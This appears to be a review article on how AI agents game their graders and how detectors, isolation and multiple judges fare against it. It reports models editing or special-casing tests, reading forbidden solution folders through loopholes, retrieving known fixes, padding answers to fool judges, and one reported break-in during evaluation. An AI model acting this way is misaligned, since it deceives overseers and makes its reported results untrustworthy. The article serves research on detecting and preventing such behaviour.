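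Even with a score of 0.93, a threshold that stops most false passes can also reject many real ones. For the best probe, Roger and colleagues set a threshold that let through 3.8% of false passes, which would be about 76 out of 2,000. If the scores of real and false passes follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold also rejects about 38% of the real passes.

The best probe also depends on failed tampering, because it learns what tampering looks like from the 3,000 cases in which the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues point out that an agent in training has a strong incentive to stop producing such cases, and they suggest that people or a separately trained model could supply examples instead. The tampering in their experiment came from hand-written templates, and nothing tried to evade the detectors. The scores show that evidence beyond the readings can exist, but they don't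 show that it would remain once an agent learns to tamper.

Results were worse on the benchmark's most realistic task, deciding whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. For example, a function meant to add x and y might return 2x instead. It would still pass tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2, even though neither test is corrupted. No method did better on this task than the simplest baselines.

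### Later detectors

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a question came with certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with others. They trained detectors on normal activity from easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on hard ones. The best detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, even though it was also given the hard questions without their labels. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Earlier tests of this kind had used a single name for each way of answering, and scores mostly fell when Johnston and colleagues varied the names, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name.

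Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) reported much higher scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspect if its loss does not move with those of trusted inputs.

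They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. The new method scored between 0.98 and 1.00. One model misbehaved whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on that model, and the best of four older methods scored 0.76. Another model had learned to make its internal activity look the same with and without the trigger. The older methods scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on it, and the new one scored 1.00.

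That last result is encouraging for anyone worried that training will teach a model to evade its detector, but this model had learned to hide from detectors that read internal activity, not from one that changes the weights. The researchers also planted every backdoor themselves, because nobody can reliably obtain models that spontaneously reason abnormally. A planted trigger may be easier to distinguish from normal behaviour than tampering that arises from ordinary work. The method also needs more computation than older ones, as well as trusted examples in which the model reached its answer by normal means.

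### Tests that a model can edit, read or not see

The bounds hold if something outside the agent limits how many measurements it can alter. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the effect of such limits by varying coding models' access to the tests used to score them. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the test accepted only 3. A program that follows the specification fails such a test, so they counted every pass as cheating.

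The models had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test. On 349 tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 still cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. All these figures are for models that could edit the tests. Restricting access had the following effects:

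| Access to the tests | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | 54% for GPT-5 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 with contradictory tests | Good |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Good |
| Hidden | Near zero for all models | Worse |

Read-only access to the tests reduced cheating most in Claude Opus 4.1 because that model cheated mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that could affect the results without any editing. They wrote programs that recognised a particular test, counted how often a test had called them, or returned an object that compared as equal to whatever the test expected.

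The near-zero rate for hidden tests is largely a result of the design, so it is less impressive than it looks. A program is unlikely to match a wrong answer that its author has never seen. Ordinary hidden tests, by contrast, are correct but incomplete, so a faulty program may pass them by luck, as 2x passed two tests of addition.

Zhong and colleagues also prevented much of the cheating more simply, by letting the models end the task and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

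They also had language models look for cheating in records of the agents' work. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on short programming puzzles but only 42–65% on the software bugs. In one case that a monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified matching a wrong test as "backward compatibility".

#### Newer models

More recent models are no better on these tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks.

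The same four models cheated on at most 2% of tasks in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), another benchmark where agents can edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs. The rate is probably lower because EvilGenie's tasks, unlike ImpossibleBench's, have honest solutions. We therefore can't infer much about a model from its cheating rate unless we also know whether it could have succeeded without cheating.

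Extra tests don't reliably catch the cheating either. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests, which the agent never sees, improved detection only slightly, while a language model acting as judge worked very well in clear cases. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may have a bug rather than be cheating.

#### Instructions instead of barriers

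In their own benchmark, Roth and colleagues left the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, and recorded every access. They varied only the instructions, across 89 command-line tasks.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

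The middle row is the most realistic because a designer rarely knows in advance which weakness an agent will find. The bottom row shows that even a specific ban may fail. GLM-5.2 complied with the wording of an instruction not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts inside, reasoning that the instruction did not forbid running them.

The rates in the top row are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should stay out, but the note only explains what the files are for. An agent with no other instruction may have treated opening them as allowed. At the end of one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The rates also cover only this folder, so they exclude any other form of cheating.

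If tampering becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder, models should cheat more on harder tasks. They did in this benchmark, where copying a solution saves more effort on a long task. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated less on harder tasks, perhaps because even cheating on a complicated task requires understanding a lot of code.

### When isolation reduces the score

The software company Cursor tested how agents score when they lose access to answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores in two environments on old software bugs whose fixes are already public. In the standard environment, agents can search the web and the project's history. The stricter one removes the history and blocks the internet, except for sites that supply software packages.

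| Model | Standard environment | Isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

These scores are for one collection, SWE-bench Pro, on which the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. An AI auditor that read Opus 4.8 Max's runs judged that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, but isolation lowered its score by only 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those bugs itself and looked up the answers anyway. The drop in score shows how much the result depended on access, but understates how often the model used that access. Part of the drop may also reflect honest work that needed the internet.

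In these runs the agents could reach the answers but not the grader, so a pass usually meant that the bug was fixed, but it was no longer good evidence of the model's ability. A few agents got closer to the grader, because the hidden tests had not been given to them but could still be found. One found a web page that exposed the hidden tests and the reference fix, and another obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its program.

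The isolated scores record what the models did behind one particular barrier, which is not evidence that the barrier would hold against an agent trying to get past it, or that an operator could keep it in place for work that needs the internet. Roth and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

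### One grader or several

When no test can show whether an answer is good, developers often use a model to grade it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that a single model grader is easy to exploit even in school mathematics. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, with no special trick to look for.

The obvious remedy is to use several graders. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used preference labels generated by a program and argued that groups of reward models effectively prevent exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements instead and identified several exploits that groups of reward models failed to prevent. Later theory fits both findings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that a shared bias never averages out. They also proved that without a shared bias, the gap to ideal training shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models,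 n, halves the gap.

Current experiments show how training can lead a model to exploit weaknesses that its graders share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a model learned school mathematics with a grader's answer to the question "Is the answer correct?" as its reward. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to pad its solutions with claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

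The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four graders from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the collapse still happened because the model found empty phrases that most of the graders accepted. This directly tested the assumption that at most f graders fail together, which failed during training. All four graders were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the result does not show how long stronger graders would keep rejecting such phrases.

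#### A doubt that five judges shared

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced how an error shared by the judges passed into the trained model. In 814 training runs, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

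The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire, that the model answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, on questions that were not used in training. It could still name most of them, and got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

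Adding judges did not help, because judges from four developers mostly rejected the same right answers. When one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three did too 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models trained on that vote stopped naming 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. The refusal rate was 5% when the copy accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all.

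A judge's errors about individual answers barely carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised which answers that judge would reward. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. So a designer should worry less about the number of grading mistakes than about whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can recognise.

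In the capitals case, the judges rejected good answers, which is the reverse of a false pass. But the effects of rewarding the wrong thing can also spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. These were 7–8 billion parameter models answering short questions, and none could tamper with the graders, so the study doesn't show how a more capable agent would search for shared weaknesses.

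#### Using disagreement, or a few known answers

Graders that disagree at least provide a warning, and one response is to drop any answer on which they differ widely. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that this may discard exactly the cases in which one grader has correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed.

In the school mathematics experiment, giving a grader known answers worked better than adding more graders. When the researchers put the correct answer into 10% of a single grader's prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had previously ended in collapse. When they put it into only 1%, accuracy fell slightly.

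Surprisingly, 1% was enough, even though at that rate a penalty normally deters cheating only if it exceeds 99 times the gain. This may be because the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the grader answers "Yes". The logarithm can never rise above zero, but it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so being caught can lower the reward far more than a successful deception can raise it.

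These known answers act as protected measurements. The model could not alter them, and because they appeared only in the grading prompt, it could not tell while writing which solutions the grader would check against a known answer. Both conditions are easy to meet in school mathematics, but much harder to meet when nobody can establish the quality of the work or when an agent can find out which of its cases have a known answer.
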